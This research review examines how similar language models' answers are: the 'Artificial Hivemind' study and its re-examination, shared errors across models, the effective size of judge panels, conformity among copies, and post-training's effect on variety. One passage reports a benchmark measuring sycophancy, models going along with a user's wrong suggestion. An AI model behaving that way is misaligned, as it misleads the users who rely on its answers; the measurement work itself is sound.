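| Chatbot users see a narrower range of claims than search users | The pages that searchers actually open | Treating forty pages as what one person reads |

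## The "Artificial Hivemind" study and its re-examination

Jiang and colleagues presented their study in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They use "Artificial Hivemind" for two findings: a model keeps giving similar answers to the same open question, and different models give similar answers to one another. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues checked the main results using both new answers and original ones that the first team had shared with them. They found about the same average similarity but disagreed with the first team about what it means, mostly about what it should be compared with.

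### What the study measured

Each model answered each of the 100 queries 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In the wider dataset, 58% of the queries ask for creative writing. The full study covers more than 70 models, and the main text focuses on 25 of them. The similarity scores are cosine similarities between embeddings from an OpenAI model.

For each model and query, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the fifty answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For two different models answering the same query, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. They also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each query and picked out the fifty most similar, which came from about eight models on average.

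Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the within-model measurement with fifteen mostly newer models and twelve metaphor topics. The mean similarity was 0.805, ranging from 0.741 for metaphors about food to 0.854 for time. The prompts and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results show no sign that newer models have become less repetitive on this measure.

Two models' answers are usually less alike than one model's own answers. In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues write that models repeat themselves "and more so" resemble one another, which the figures contradict if "more so" is a claim about size. The newer data show the same pattern. All 750 answers to a topic had an average Rao's *Q* of 0.341, and without the pairs that came from a single model, the mean similarity is about 0.65 between different models, compared with 0.805 within one. The similarity between models may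 still be the more surprising result, since different companies built many of them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the similarity of answers depended on the exact wording of a query. They had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of thirty queries and collected twenty answers to every version from each of 42 models. Answers to the original wording had a mean similarity of 0.821 to one another and 0.781 to answers to the paraphrases. Rewording made little difference, although real users probably phrase the same request in more varied ways than GPT-4.1 did.

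Some of the queries leave little room for variety. The researchers had 86 people judge 100 queries, with three people per query. A majority considered 89 of the queries open-ended, but about 19% of the individual ratings put the number of reasonable answers below three. One query in the dataset asks for a paraphrase of a sentence about whether a domain name is "included in our scope". Any two correct answers must mean the same thing, so a similarity above 0.8 is no sign of a problem. Mean similarity was slightly lower, as expected, for queries where at least one person saw room for more than twenty answers (0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest).

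### What a similarity of 0.8 means

The study's only reference point for its similarity scores was pairs of answers to different queries. Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed this baseline and found a median of about 0.11, with 99.95% of the pairs scoring below 0.8. A score of 0.8 looks extraordinary by comparison because the paired answers can be about unrelated topics. One might be a blurb for an invented religion called The Next Exodus Society, and the other a 100-word answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people who answered the same question would also score far above 0.11, simply because they would both write about that question.

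Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The answers in each pair share a language, a topic, a rough length and the tone of a chatbot. If these pairs score close to 0.8, a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

They looked for such pairs in two ways, using the original answers from 43 models to 50 queries. The first method sorted the vectors into clusters and paired answers from different clusters. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.723. In the second, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of fifteen queries and assigned each answer one main idea. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703.

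| Pairs of answers to the same query | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different labelled ideas | 54% | 20% |
| Any two answers from one model, in the original study | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with settings meant to increase variety, and the figures at the ordinary settings are at least as high. The 79% quoted earlier is a share of averages, so it isn't comparable with these shares of individual pairs. The study's pairs score above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

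As a rough estimate, suppose 20% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, as in the labelled data, and every pair with the same idea does. For 61% of all pairs to score above 0.8, just over half must share an idea. If we replace the 20% with the 32% figure from clustering, the share falls to about 43%. Some pairs with the same idea surely score below 0.8, which would raise both estimates.

The estimates may also be too high. The pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models, so nearly all of them contain answers from two different models, while the 61% is for pairs from one model. A model that begins every metaphor with the same formula would give more similar answers even if its ideas varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's style adds almost nothing to similarity when the queries differ. The median similarity was 0.111 for answers from one model and 0.109 for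 answers from different models. Style could matter more when the topic is the same, and they acknowledge that their data can't settle whether it does.

The stricter comparison also depends on how finely the answers are divided. If a labeller splits one idea into two, pairs that share an idea count as different, and the baseline rises. The main clustering algorithm gave no usable result on 34 of the 50 queries, so the researchers used another algorithm for those, set to find five clusters. Changing that setting moved the median only slightly, to 0.715 with three clusters and 0.728 with eight. Clustering and labelling gave similar medians, which is reassuring, but no human has checked either set of groups.

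In the clustering analysis, the baseline cosine for pairs with different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 queries and was above 0.8 on 11 of them. No single cutoff can therefore mean the same thing for every query, so an evaluator using cosine should estimate the baseline separately for each one.

Average similarity can mislead in the same way. The next table compares six of the twelve metaphor topics. The similarities are converted from Rao's *Q*. The shares are averages over two samples of 100 answers, and Claude Fable 5 labelled each answer with one main idea.

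| Topic | Mean similarity of all 750 answers | Share with the most common idea |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.72 | 72% |
| Time | 0.70 | 68% |
| Ambition | 0.69 | 30% |
| Hope | 0.68 | 24% |
| Travel | 0.65 | 42% |
| Nature | 0.60 | 23% |

Metaphors about time and ambition have almost the same mean similarity, yet the most common idea accounts for over two thirds of the time metaphors and under a third of the ambition metaphors. These shares are imprecise (the two samples for ambition gave 34% and 25%), but not enough to explain the gap. Across all twelve topics, the rank correlation between mean similarity and the share of the most common idea was 0.68, so mean similarity carries some information about ideas but is a poor guide to any one topic.

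### Eight models out of twenty-five

If the models' answers had nothing in common, the fifty most similar answers to a query would all come from one model. Jiang and colleagues use this case as their reference, and the average they observed, eight models, looks high compared with it. They give no figure for the opposite extreme, in which the models are so alike that knowing which one wrote an answer doesn't help predict its content.

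Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that figure by treating the fifty answers as a random draw from the pool of 1,250. Each model wrote 50 of the 1,250, so the chance that the first answer drawn comes from some other model is 1,200/1,250. The chance that all fifty do is

(1,200/1,250) × (1,199/1,249) × … × (1,151/1,201) ≈ 0.125.

Each model therefore has about a 0.875 chance of appearing at least once, so the expected number of the 25 models that appear is 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9. The observed number, eight, is about a third of the way from 1 to 21.9.

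As they point out, the most similar answers aren't a random draw, so 21.9 is only a rough guide. The count also mostly reflects the models that repeat themselves most closely, so it could be low even if every model had the same idea. Suppose all 25 models always compare time to a river, but one of them uses exactly the same sentence fifty times. Those fifty answers are the most similar in the pool, so the count is 1. A count of eight could likewise mean that eight models share a stock sentence while the other seventeen use the same idea in looser wording.

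A better reference would be the count for 25 sources known to be diverse, answering the same query, but nobody seems to have collected that yet. The figure of eight and the study's word-for-word matches both show that different models produce some near-duplicate answers. Without the better reference, the figure can't show how far the models have converged overall.

### The river and the weaver

The study's most famous example is a plot of answers to the prompt about time. Jiang and colleagues originally wrote that the answers "form just two primary clusters", a large one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

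To draw such a plot, researchers reduce each answer's vector to two numbers. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the two directions in which the answers vary most and discards the rest. In the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues received, those two directions account for only about 18% of the variation. Answers that overlap in the plot may therefore be far apart in the full vectors, so the number of visible clumps does not reliably indicate the number of ideas.

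Schaeffer and colleagues also ran three clustering algorithms on these 2,150 answers from 43 models and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters. They count this as evidence against the two-cluster description, but it is weak evidence because the number of clusters depends so much on the algorithm and its settings. When they cut the data to 750 answers, to match the size of their own set, two of the three algorithms gave between one and three clusters. Some coarse settings gave exactly two on the full data.

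The images themselves are better evidence. Claude Fable 5 recorded every image in every answer, so an answer with several metaphors counts in several rows of this table.

| Image | Original answers (43 models) | New answers (15 models) | New answers that offer one metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Thief | 4.5% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
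| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% | 3.6% |

The river is by far the most common image in the original answers, and the weaver is less common than the thief. Of the 1,995 original answers with a single image, 92% use the river and only 13 use weaving.

The long tail of other images comes largely from models that reply with lists, so leaving those models out lowers the effective number for the new answers from 6.23 to 1.86. In the original answers, one Qwen model that wrote long brainstorms supplied 37% of the recorded images, and leaving it out lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05. Both values are close to 2 because one image is very common and many others are rare, so they don't support the two-cluster description.

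The correction means the answers in this example are more repetitive than the study described. If 90% of answers from 43 models mention a river, they are more concentrated than answers split between rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute only the claim of two clusters, not the concentration. The rare images could still matter to anyone trying to make answers more varied, since an image that a model already produces occasionally is probably easier to elicit than one it never produces.

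The 43 models are a different set from the 25 behind the famous plot. All 43 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the study also covered commercial models. Schaeffer and colleagues have therefore not relabelled the exact answers in the plot, which may include more weavers than the set they received. The topic of time also favours the hivemind claim, since it was among the most repetitive of the twelve topics. A reader who knew only the river metaphor would expect much less variety in metaphors about nature or hope than the models produced.

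### The missing human answers

People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, as well as George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued that people ordinarily think of time as something that moves. The models' 90% doesn't show whether they are narrower than people, because that depends on how many people would also write about a river. If nine in ten would, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if three in ten would, the models are much narrower.

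Identical answers from two models may also be weak evidence that the models are alike. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of asking people to complete the phrase "as busy as a". Most English speakers would presumably write "bee", but nobody would conclude from this that they share a mind.

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings of the models' answers, but they didn't ask people to answer the queries themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, in which crowdworkers answered three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and so didn't report the results as a baseline. A credible collection of human answers would need attention checks and some way to verify who wrote each one.

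For the time metaphor alone, a hundred people each writing one metaphor under supervision would be enough to estimate the share who choose a river to within about 10 percentage points. That would easily distinguish a human share of 90% from one of 60%. Covering all 100 queries would take far more work, and no collection of supervised human answers to the study's prompts exists yet.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide the closest substitute in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, keeping only prompts with at least three human answers. They then had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt fifty times, using the same temperature, top-p and embedding model as the Hivemind study.

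| Two answers to the same prompt from | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

Each person answered only once, so the fairest comparison is between how alike different models' answers are and how alike different people's answers are. The gap is 0.093. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs each included one of two very small models, which often wrote gibberish in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

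With only about three human answers per prompt, the human figure for any single prompt is very uncertain. But the measure isn't biased by sample size, so most of the noise should cancel over 390 prompts. Length is a more serious concern, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and used another embedding model, the gap between one model and different people shrank only from 0.143 to 0.134. They didn't repeat this check for the gap between different models and different people. Cutting is also a crude way to match lengths, because it mostly compares the openings of the models' answers with complete human ones.

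The objection that cosine is a poor measure of ideas also applies to these figures. Volunteers differ in how formally they write and how much they explain, which lowers the similarity of their answers even if they make the same point. Davey and colleagues also found the gap between one model and different people when they counted shared runs of four characters, but that measures wording. Their data are good evidence that models' texts are more alike than people's on these prompts, but don't show whether people had more ideas.

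The human average of 0.657 is lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. If the prompts were comparable, this would suggest that models' common style makes their answers similar even when the ideas differ, and that comparing against the stricter baseline understates how alike the answers are. But that baseline ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across queries, so the choice of prompts could easily explain a difference of 0.05. Testing this would require human answers to the original queries, sorted by idea in the same way as the models' answers.

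### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues released a new version on 6 October 2026, a few weeks after the re-examination. The main measurements are unchanged, including the 79%, the range of 0.71 to 0.82 and the count of about eight models, but the interpretation is more cautious. They now state that answers to different queries are not a matched baseline for answers to the same query, and they describe the river and the weaver as visually prominent regions of the plot. In the original, they called for changes to training because one sampling method had failed to restore variety. They now present such changes as one part of a wider approach.

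All three changes correspond to criticisms by Schaeffer and colleagues, so the changes may well be a response. The new version also acknowledges that the queries are all in English, that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation, and that the study doesn't establish what causes the sameness.

The abstract has hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues still call the effect "pronounced" and different models' answers "strikingly similar", and they still write "and more so" about the similarity between models. Someone who reads only the abstract will take away a stronger claim than the revised text makes. People who cite the study should check which version they are relying on.

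## Similarity between different models and among copies that see each other's answers

Someone who distrusts a model's answer may ask several other models, or several copies of the same one. This helps only if the answers amount to more than one opinion. On an open question, the evaluator has to find out how much of the total variety comes from differences between the models. If the question has a right answer, it matters more whether the models make the same mistakes. Copies that can read each other's answers may also agree simply because they follow one another.

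### Variety within and between models

Ecologists measure the species diversity of a region in three ways. Alpha is the average diversity within a single site, beta is how much the sites differ, and gamma is the diversity of all the sites pooled. The same measures apply to language models if each model is treated as a site and each idea as a species.

With the effective numbers used earlier, alpha is *e* raised to the average of the models' entropies. Gamma is the effective number for the pooled answers, with every model weighted equally. Beta is gamma divided by alpha. It is 1 if all the models have the same output distribution, and it equals the number of models if no two of them share an idea.

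Here are three invented sets of three models that answer the prompt about time:

| Set | Answers | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow but different | Each model has its own favourite among river, thief and weaver, which it gives 80% of the time, and gives the other two 10% each | 1.89 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| Narrow and alike | All three give river 80%, thief 10% and weaver 10% | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
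| Varied and alike | All three give each image a third of the time | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Consulting a second model is worthwhile only in the first set. In the second, all three models keep giving the river as their answer. In the third, a user could get the same variety by asking one model again. Gamma alone can't distinguish the first set from the third.

Beta tends to come out slightly too high. If an evaluator divided 150 answers from a single model into three groups, the groups would differ a little by chance, and beta would exceed 1. To check for this, the evaluator can shuffle the model names among the answers many times and see whether the real beta is larger than the shuffled ones. The split into alpha and beta also requires more than one answer per model, because with only one, alpha is always 1.

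Rao's *Q* can be split by subtraction instead. In the metaphor data that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the average *Q* was 0.191 within a model and 0.341 for all fifteen models pooled. The difference of 0.150 is the variety between models, about 44% of the total. Fifteen models therefore gave noticeably more variety than one, although some of that variety is probably stylistic.

People's answers may still differ from one another much more than models' answers do. Wenger and Kenett (2026) found in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* that different models' responses resembled one another far more than different people's did, even after controlling for key confounding variables. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, the researchers gave three standard verbal creativity tasks to 22 models and 102 people recruited online, and screened out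 bots and people who failed attention checks. This screening partly provides the supervised human baseline that the Hivemind study lacks. If some people pasted in a chatbot's answers anyway, the true gap between people and models is probably larger.

### Whether models are growing more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave two sets of prompts to 69 models from 12 providers. The first set was the Alternate Uses Task, a psychology test that asks for original uses of a common object such as a shoe or a hammer. They used ten objects and got usable answers from 68 models. The second set was the 100 prompts from the Hivemind study, for which 67 models gave usable answers. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature and top-p of 1.

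The researchers grouped the 27 months that had a model release into nine consecutive periods of three such months each. Within each period, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between answers to the same prompt from different providers' models. They left out pairs from the same provider because shared architecture or training data could make their answers alike. Then they fitted a straight line to the distances over the nine periods.

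| Prompts | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last | Slope per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Hivemind prompts | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, the fitted line falls by 0.11 (about a fifth) on the psychology test but by only 0.013 (about 4%) on the prompts from real users. To check that providers with many models didn't account for the decline, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The slope was negative every time on both sets.

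This makes it unlikely that the trend depends on which model represents a provider. But all 1,000 runs used the same prompts, so we can't tell from this check whether ten other objects would give a similar slope. The early periods also contain few models, and Patel and colleagues note that the most influential data points are concentrated there. I think the decline on the psychology test is fairly well supported for those ten objects, but the decline on the Hivemind prompts is too small to rely on yet. The distance between models doesn't measure how inventive any one answer is, so the study's suggestion that models are becoming less creative doesn't follow.

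Collecting only one answer per prompt creates another difficulty. The average distance between two models' answers equals the average of their within-model distances plus half the squared distance between their average vectors. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the distance between different models averaged about 0.352 and the distance within a model 0.195, so variety within each model accounted for more than half of the distance between models. That distance can therefore fall because each model's answers have become less varied, because the models' typical answers have moved closer together, or both. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers would describe the models better.

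In their Copenhagen study, which compared models with web search, Wright and colleagues found that newer versions made more varied claims than older ones in three of four model families, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Qwen was the exception. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because the study measured variety within each model. Suppose one older model always writes "river" and another always writes "thief", while their successors each use both images half the time. Each model now has two ideas instead of one, but because they are the same two, the chance that the models' answers match has risen from zero to 50%.

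Other differences in design could explain the contrast. The Copenhagen team asked about encyclopedic topics and used 200 differently worded prompts for each, so a model could score well by responding to the wording. Patel and colleagues compared answers to identical prompts that mostly called for invention. The newest models in the Copenhagen study date from 2025, while the decline on the Hivemind prompts is most visible from 2025 onwards.

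Length may also matter. Longer answers would raise the Copenhagen measure, but longer lists of uses for a shoe might become more alike, because each would include more of the obvious uses and the trend study compared each list as a single text. Patel and colleagues list response length among the checks left for future work. Researchers could show which explanation is right by collecting fifty answers per prompt from old and new models and reporting alpha and beta for each generation.

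### Shared mistakes

When a question has a right answer, two good models often agree simply because both are usually right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were picked at random |
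|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Models from the same company agreed more than others, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where known, architecture and size. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

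Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, weaker models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the first model had made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and the paper concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

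Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, picking among them at random is an easy baseline to exceed, much like the comparison with unrelated prompts in the Hivemind study. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much measured similarity depends on the choice of baseline (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers). If half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, two models that each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right will each have an overall accuracy of 50%. A baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on 50% of questions. The figure is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), even if the models are unrelated.

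Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. Models appeared strongly correlated when the analysis ignored item difficulty, but the excess correlation shrank greatly once difficulty was included, and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

This doesn't show that the shared errors are harmless. The researchers entered every answer option as a separate item, so an option that nearly all the models wrongly choose counts as a difficult item, and their shared mistake becomes part of the baseline. That is reasonable for testing whether some models resemble each other more than the questions can explain. But a person who polls ten models gets a wrong result whether the models fail together because of common training or because of a misleading question.

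The second experiment shows how an estimate can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation among them fell to the level of noise, because a question then counted as difficult if it was difficult for OpenAI's models. As they added other companies' models, the similarity reappeared. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They advise deciding beforehand which causes of agreement the baseline may account for, including a diverse set of models and questions, and trying several reasonable baselines. They consider the question of excess similarity unresolved for the HELM data. In the more varied Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer and family rather than by overall accuracy or type of question, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some real similarity remains.

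The practical harm from similar models depends on the decision. In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had each of twenty firms rank applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms ranked people at random. But random ranking is an odd ideal, because twenty firms that all ranked applicants perfectly would interview the same quarter and leave out 75%. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's answers.

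### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose that ten voters answer the same questions, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, with an error counted as 1 and a right answer as 0. The effective number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This divisor also widened the intervals for answers clustered by prompt. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each voter is right with probability *p*, one vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of votes has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* votes then has variance *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes would have the same variance.

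For ten voters with *r* = 0.6, this gives 10/6.4, or about 1.6 votes. Adding voters hardly helps because the result cannot exceed 1/*r* (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

| Error correlation | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Errors by copies of one model are correlated across questions, even though each answer is a separate random draw, because the model is much more likely to be wrong on some questions than on others. For example, a model answering yes-or-no questions might be right 95.5% of the time on four questions in five, but only 18% of the time on the fifth, which contains a trap. Its overall accuracy is then 80%, and the correlation between two copies' errors, *r*, is 0.6.

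When two copies agree, they are right 84% of the time, compared with 94% for two independent voters who are each right 80% of the time on every question. When ten copies all agree, they are still wrong about one time in nineteen. Ten independent voters of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong only about once for every million times they were unanimously right. Majority voting doesn't raise the model's accuracy above 80% either, because with enough copies the majority is right on the four ordinary questions and wrong on the trap. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes this danger in systems built from many similar agents, where failure looks like successful corroboration.

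Correlations among different models used as judges are lower than 0.6 in some cases, but still high enough to reduce a panel to the equivalent of two or three independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any of its members. The correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. At those rates, ten judges from one family would be worth 1.7 votes and ten from different families 2.5, so adding a new family should help more than adding a new prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They were worth about two votes, which implies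 an average correlation of roughly 0.44.

Evaluators can easily overestimate *r* by correlating the judges' verdicts instead of their errors. Two perfect judges' verdicts would have a correlation of 1, although neither judge makes any errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses the same problem in one model's repeated judgments by computing the correlation separately for items that are truly correct and truly incorrect. With all items pooled, two models that reason before answering appeared to repeat themselves far more than the others, but this difference vanished once the two groups of items were separated. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among thirteen judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which put the ceiling at about 2.0 and 1.4 votes. Those correlations appear to be between the judges' scores. If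 so, some of the agreement comes from judges recognising the same good answers, and the panel is worth more than the ceilings suggest.

Measuring errors requires known answers, which people often lack when they consult a panel of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict shared failures without them. The researchers collected about 190,000 answers to the Hivemind prompts from 38 model configurations, compared them by meaning and by how well they compress, and used the results to predict which models fail together on benchmarks. If the link in the title holds for other tasks, an evaluator could choose a more independent panel by comparing models' answers to open questions, without an answer key.

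### When copies see each other's answers

All the agreement described so far arose between models that never saw each other's answers. Copies that do see each other's answers may also conform, which means changing an answer because of what the others said. For example, if seven of ten copies choose option A and three choose option B, and then all ten choose A after reading the tally, agreement rises from 70% to 100% without any new evidence. If the later copies in a sequence always follow the first, their errors have a correlation of 1, and a panel of any size gives no more information than one vote.

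An evaluator can't distinguish conformity from ordinary sameness using only the final answers, and so also needs the answers the copies gave beforehand. To get both, the evaluator can have each copy answer alone, then show it answers that supposedly came from its peers, and ask again. The evaluator should write the peers' answers and make them wrong on some questions. The evaluator must also ask a control group of copies twice without showing them any answers, because some will switch anyway. If 40 of 100 copies switch from B to A after seeing nine peers choose A, and 10 of 100 in the control group make the same switch, the effect of the peers' answers is 30 percentage points.

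The first tests should show a copy only its peers' answers, not their reasons, since a copy that changes its answer after reading a good argument isn't merely conforming. Switching can be sensible even then, because nine independent votes for A would be strong evidence against one vote for B. But nine votes from copies with an error correlation of 0.6 carry only as much evidence as about 1.6 independent votes, so a copy that treats them as independent will switch too readily. Comparing cases where the peers are right with cases where they are wrong shows whether the exchange improves accuracy or only agreement.

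*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested sixteen models from eight providers on a set of exercises, asking each question four times, then repeated the test with a wrong answer and a plausible but faulty justification in the prompt. The change in accuracy measures sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests. It doesn't measure conformity to peers, because a model may treat a user's suggestion differently from another model's vote, and the faulty justification may persuade it regardless of who offered it. Measuring conformity would require repeating the experiment with the wrong answer coming from other copies of the model, without the justification.

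Seeing another answer can also make a copy give a different one. In the translation study described earlier, a model that could see its first translation almost never repeated it. The request probably matters a great deal, because "give another version" invites a different answer, while "what is the correct answer?" gives a copy a reason to join the majority. People who run several copies can guard against conformity by saving every copy's answer before any copy sees the others'. The saved answers still share the model's blind spots, but the evaluator can compare them with the answers given after discussion and count how many copies switched.

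## What narrows or widens a model's answers

Suppose an assistant compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and its base model does so in 50%. Post-training may be the cause, but the assistant probably also received the prompt in a chat format, perhaps with a system prompt, and perhaps was sampled at a different temperature. To find out what made the difference, an evaluator keeps the prompts, the number of samples and the measures of variety the same, changes one of these possible causes, and samples again.

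The evaluator also has to check the quality of the answers each time and use several measures of variety to distinguish new ideas from new wording.

### Training, stage by stage

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 released its weights after every stage of post-training, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure each stage's effect. They compared thirteen versions on fifteen tasks, including summaries, maths and fiction, at a temperature of 0.6. All thirteen come from the same base model and fall into three groups. Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct versions answer directly, and RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

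The other two lines are trained in the usual three stages: example answers, preference training on ranked answers (here by direct preference optimization, or DPO) and reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in mean cosine distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
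|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The paper reports that variety drops most at the example stage for Think and in preference training for Instruct. In the table, Instruct's first loss is larger than its second, but only because the first is measured from the base model. Instruct's training started from the Think model that had already learned from examples, so Instruct began at 38% of the base model's variety, rose to 62% during its own example stage, and fell to 39% in preference training. More training on examples can evidently widen a model's answers as well as narrow them.

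Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training examples came from. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but Think's examples also consist of long reasoning, while Instruct's leave reasoning out. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on the same number of answers, all of the same kind, with each copy's answers coming from two, five or ten models.

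Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a different model family. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they had versions of Tulu 3, which is built on a Llama base model, continue poems. The diversity score, again based on cosine distance, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. Training on examples removed about half of the base model's diversity, and preference training removed about another fifth.

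Earlier comparisons of base and trained models tended to attribute the loss of variety to one stage. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety, and West and Potts (2025) found base models more varied than trained ones. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, while Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the drop on reasoning problems to the example stage. These results needn't conflict, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left.

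Some of the variety was lost because the models made fewer mistakes. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the final Think model in 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers. The share of the loss that remained was 57% to 64% on maths, 83% on a test of following instructions, and less than 10% on one of the two programming tests, where nearly all the narrowing came from removing errors.

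Fiction has no correct answers to filter by. For story prompts, the mean distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think and Instruct models, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The better stories were also less varied, but the experiment can't show whether developers could have improved the stories without reducing variety.

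The wording of the stories didn't narrow, and in the Think line a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The range of ideas may have shrunk less than the embeddings suggest, since nobody counted plots and an entailment model still found more contradiction than agreement between the final models' stories.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning was steering the Think models towards the same answers. They began each answer with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. Variety rose slightly in fiction and hardly changed elsewhere, while accuracy dropped on most tasks. They conclude that changes made when the model is used can't fix the problem alone. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because removing the reasoning is only one of many such changes, and some others work better.

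### The chat format

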